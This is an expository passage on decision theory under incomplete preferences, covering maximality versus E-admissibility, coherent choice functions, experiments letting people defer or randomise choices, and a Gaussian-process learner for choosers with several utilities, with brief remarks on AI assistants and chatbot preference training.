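Under a rule called maximality, she rejects an act only if some other single act is better at every probability in her set. She accepts all three, because the rain bet is worse than $4.50 at 0.4 and the dry bet is worse at 0.6. Under E-admissibility, she accepts an act only if it is best at one or more of the probabilities. She then rejects the $4.50, because at every probability one of the bets is worth at least $5. These two rules are the undominated and best-on-one rules, with probabilities in place of utilities.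 Max–min expected utility picks only the $4.50.

The case for E-admissibility is that, whatever the chance of rain, one of the bets is better than $4.50. Someone who follows maximality can reply that she doesn't know which one. But if she can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets, the toss is worth $5 whatever the probability of rain, so maximality also rejects the $4.50. In general, the two rules agree if her set of probabilities has no gaps and the menu includes every random mixture of its acts.

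### What larger menus add

In this example, she accepts both acts from every pair under either rule. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that maximality, unlike E-admissibility, depends only on comparisons between pairs of acts. An observer who offers only pairs will never find out whether she would reject the $4.50 from the full menu.

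Choices from pairs can also fail to reveal what she believes. Suppose $5.50 replaces the $4.50, and two people have different beliefs about rain. One thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The other has heard two forecasts, one of exactly 0.4 and one of exactly 0.6, and can't decide between them. Both people accept both acts from every pair. Under E-admissibility, only the first person accepts the $5.50 from the full menu, because it is best when the chance of rain is between 0.45 and 0.55. The second person rejects it because one of the bets is worth $6 at either forecast.

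Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane call a choice function coherent if the person accepts exactly the acts that maximise expected utility for at least one pair in a fixed set of probability-utility pairs. In 2010 they proved that when only the probabilities are in doubt, any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices from some menu, even if the sets have gaps or odd shapes.

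De Bock and De Cooman interpret the rejection of an act from a larger menu to mean that at least one of the other acts is better. When the woman rejects the $4.50, the observer learns that the rain bet or the dry bet is better, but not which. A list of preferences between pairs can't express this "or". De Bock and De Cooman derive coherence axioms from this interpretation and prove that any choice function satisfying them comes from a set of rankings, which may be incomplete. The person rejects an act when every ranking in the set puts another act on the menu above it. Stricter axioms narrow these rankings to ones that come from probabilities.

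### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

In most experiments, people have to pick an option, so their choices can't reveal that they find two options incomparable. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) let students either pick an option or leave the choice to a fair random draw. The students made 21 choices between two urns, each holding a total of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their colour came out. Urn A went from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Urn B's mix stayed the same throughout, and the students weren't told what it was.

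Each step makes urn A slightly better or worse, so a student who is indifferent at one step should have a firm preference at the next. Expected utility and max–min expected utility both predict that she will use the random draw at most once. But a student who thinks her chance with urn B is between 0.33 and 0.47 can't rank the urns when her chance with urn A is 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45. Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48% used the draw more than once. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 others who made a plainly inferior choice, but including them gave similar results.

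Mistakes and thresholds don't seem to explain this. When €7.50 for certain replaced urn B, 90% of students used the draw at most once. When urn B's prize rose to €20, students used the draw at higher chances of winning with urn A, as Bewley's theory predicts.

Some people may like leaving things to chance, and Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tested for this in a further experiment in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. Among participants with the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had the pattern, so roughly a quarter of all participants clearly fitted incomplete preferences.

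In a 2006 experiment by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, people could commit to a lottery with slightly increased prizes, commit to a slightly increased amount of cash, or wait a week and then choose between the original lottery and the original cash. Some people gave up the increase and waited, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted as a sign of incomparability. But a person with complete preferences may also wait if she thinks her tastes could change within the week.

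*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with real goods. Students saw all 26 menus of two or more that can be made from five headsets. Some had to pick a headset every time, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". One student in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had deferred on that menu then had to choose from it, after paying £1 in one experiment or 50p in another. About 35% of the students who could defer did so at least once, and most of them deferred on many menus.

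Among the students who could defer, 71% made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. Part of this gap arises because people who choose less often have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the proportion of random choosers whose choices from the same menus would have fitted a single ranking. This narrows the gap to 61% against 57%.

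The difference was larger among indecisive students. Among the third who scored highest on an indecisiveness questionnaire, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. We would expect this if having to choose between incomparable headsets causes inconsistency, although the students could also have deferred for other reasons. In the first experiment, 58 students deferred even when the menu contained only one headset, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them.

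Nielsen and Rigotti asked more than 1,300 people directly which of two gambles they preferred, and let them answer that they were indifferent or didn't know. The gambles were on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to predict what she would choose in a question she never saw, and paid her according to the prediction. This gave her a reason to answer honestly and not to guess when she was uncertain. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but people gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. In a version with more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% gave it at least once.

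When the same people later had to choose, they violated transitivity far more often, and incomparability and indifference explained about a third of the violations. 95% of participants reversed at least one preference they had called strict. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as incomparability that people hadn't noticed or reported. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) similarly treats reversals between different ways of asking as a sign that people lack a clear preference. But people often choose differently when they face the same lotteries again, so ordinary mistakes could explain many of the reversals. The best evidence for Nielsen and Rigotti's interpretation is that people reversed themselves most often on the questions that other participants couldn't answer.

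Experiments have produced conflicting evidence about the source of incomparability. Cettolin and Riedl found little of it when the probabilities were known, which suggests that it comes from uncertain beliefs. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 43% of people who were unsure of their beliefs reported incomparability, but so did 36% of those who were sure, and stating the probability made almost no difference. They conclude that most of it comes from uncertain tastes. Both could be right, since Cettolin and Riedl's test detects incomparability only if it extends over at least two steps of five balls. An adviser would want to know the source, because information about probabilities doesn't help someone who is unsure of her tastes.

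### A learner for several utilities

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, extend the Gaussian process method to people who accept several acts. Their learner assumes that a person has d utilities, v₁ to v_d, and follows the undominated rule, with some errors. The probability that x seems better than y on all of them is

D(x, y) = Φ((v₁(x) − v₁(y))/σ) × … × Φ((v_d(x) − v_d(y))/σ),

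where σ sets the size of the errors. The likelihood of the accepted set C(A) is then

∏ [1 − D(x, y) − D(y, x)] × ∏ [1 − ∏ (1 − D(x, z))].

The first product runs over all pairs x, y of accepted acts, and makes it likely that neither beats the other on every utility. The second product runs over the rejected acts z, and the product inside it runs over the accepted acts x. The second product makes it likely that, for each rejected act, at least one accepted act beats it on every utility.

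With two utilities and σ = 1, if x is 1 higher than y on one utility and 1 lower on the other, D is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13 in each direction, so the person accepts both acts 73% of the time. If x is 1 higher on both utilities, she accepts only x 71% of the time and both acts 27% of the time. With a single utility, D(x, y) and D(y, x) always add up to 1, so under the model she never accepts both.

Each utility has its own Gaussian process prior. Swapping v₁ and v₂ leaves every choice the same, so the posterior has several equally high peaks and is harder to compute than with one utility. These peaks rule out Laplace's approximation, so Benavoli and colleagues use a variational method.

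Larger menus also make the problem harder. If the person rejects y from {x, y}, x must be better on every utility. If she accepts four acts and rejects a fifth, any one of the four, or any combination of them, could be what beats it. In a simulation with two utilities, estimates from menus of five acts were less accurate than estimates from the same number of menus of three. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* notes that the amount of computation can grow factorially with menu size.

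To choose the number of utilities, the learner starts with one and adds more until its predictions stop improving. It scores each number by predicting the choice from every menu using only the other menus, then adding up the log probabilities it gave to what the person accepted. Refitting the model for every omitted menu would be slow, so the learner reweights samples from the full posterior. Samples that fit the omitted choice badly get more weight, which approximates a posterior that never used that choice. A few samples could dominate the result, so the learner smooths the largest weights.

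With 150 simulated menus of three acts, the scores were −3,213 for one utility, −69 for two, −80 for three and −91 for four, so the method correctly picked two. It also found the right number in five other datasets, but in every case the choices came from exactly the kind of rule the learner assumes. With real people, the result would be the number of utilities that predicts best, which needn't be the number of things they care about. For example, if speed and battery life rank a set of laptops in the same order, one utility can represent both. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) notes that mathematicians call the smallest number of complete rankings that can together represent an incomplete ranking its dimension.

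The five further datasets contain measurements of real products and materials, but the choices are simulated. In the AM (additive manufacturing) data, for example, the acts are printer settings, and the utilities are the measured roughness, strength and elongation of the printed object. The chooser accepts both settings in a pair unless one is better on all three measures. Benavoli and colleagues compared their learner with a one-utility learner, which needs a single answer for every pair. When the chooser accepted both options, they gave the one-utility learner either the option that was better on two of the three measures or one picked by coin flip. The table shows accuracy on new pairs.

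| Data | Several utilities | One utility, majority answers | One utility, coin-flip answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| EDM | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Jura | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Slump | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Vehicle | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The learner with several utilities did better in every case except Slump with majority answers. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the learners had to predict different things and coin flips are unpredictable. The majority column is the fairer test, and the differences there are between 2 and 6 percentage points. Benavoli and colleagues also note that the one-utility learner would be the best model if the forced answers came from a fixed weighting of the measures.

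### What forced answers hide

People may not apply such a weighting consistently. In their work on machine assistants, Benavoli and colleagues show how this can make a perfectly consistent person look erratic. Suppose someone has two utilities for laptops, speed and lightness, and would accept both laptops if she could. When she has to pick one, she gives speed a weight w and lightness a weight of 1 − w. The weight varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average of t and a standard deviation of τ. If x is ahead of y by g₁ on speed and by g₂ on lightness, then

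P(x over y) ≈ Φ((t g₁ + (1 − t) g₂) / (τ |g₁ − g₂|)).

Let t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. If x is ahead by 3 on speed and behind by 2 on lightness, she picks x whenever w is above 0.4, which is 84% of the time. If x is ahead by 0.5 on both utilities, she picks it every time. The average weighted gap is 0.5 in both cases, so a probit model with the same noise for every pair predicts the same error rate for both cases and can't fit her choices. A learner given only the forced answers would infer that she makes mistakes, although she never chooses an act that is worse on both utilities.

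This conclusion can change how a machine treats her, because in the assistance game a machine that is certain of her utility and thinks she makes mistakes never asks her. If she makes no mistakes and can report that two acts are incomparable, and the machine represents both her utilities, acting alone never dominates asking her. Benavoli and colleagues consider the usual way of training chatbots "flawed from the start" because annotators have to choose one answer even when they find the two incomparable.

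How much harm this does depends on how often people face incomparable options. Nielsen and Rigotti found so few such cases that they expect forced choices to approximate people's tastes relatively well in simple experiments. Forced choosers may also work out what they want as they go. In the headset experiments, the odds of an inconsistent forced choice fell by about 5% with each new menu. Excluding the first five choices narrowed the gap in consistency between forced and unforced choosers from 14 percentage points to 8. A separate lottery experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference. Long, complicated chatbot answers may be harder to compare than headsets or simple gambles, but none of these experiments tested that.

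Forced answers also give information that an accepted set leaves out. If the laptop buyer accepts both laptops, this shows that her utilities conflict but not how much weight she gives to each. If she has to choose and picks the faster one 84% of the time, the learner has evidence that the extra speed usually matters more to her than the extra load.

An observer can allow for incomparability even when people have no way to report it. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility instead of a single number, so two options can be incomparable when their ranges overlap. They use overall choice totals to derive bounds on how these utilities are distributed across people, and they apply the method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

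An observer who can design the questions can collect both kinds of evidence by asking first which acts the person would accept, and then which one the person would take if forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti asked the same people both kinds of question, so they could trace some of the intransitive forced choices to gambles those people had been unable to rank.
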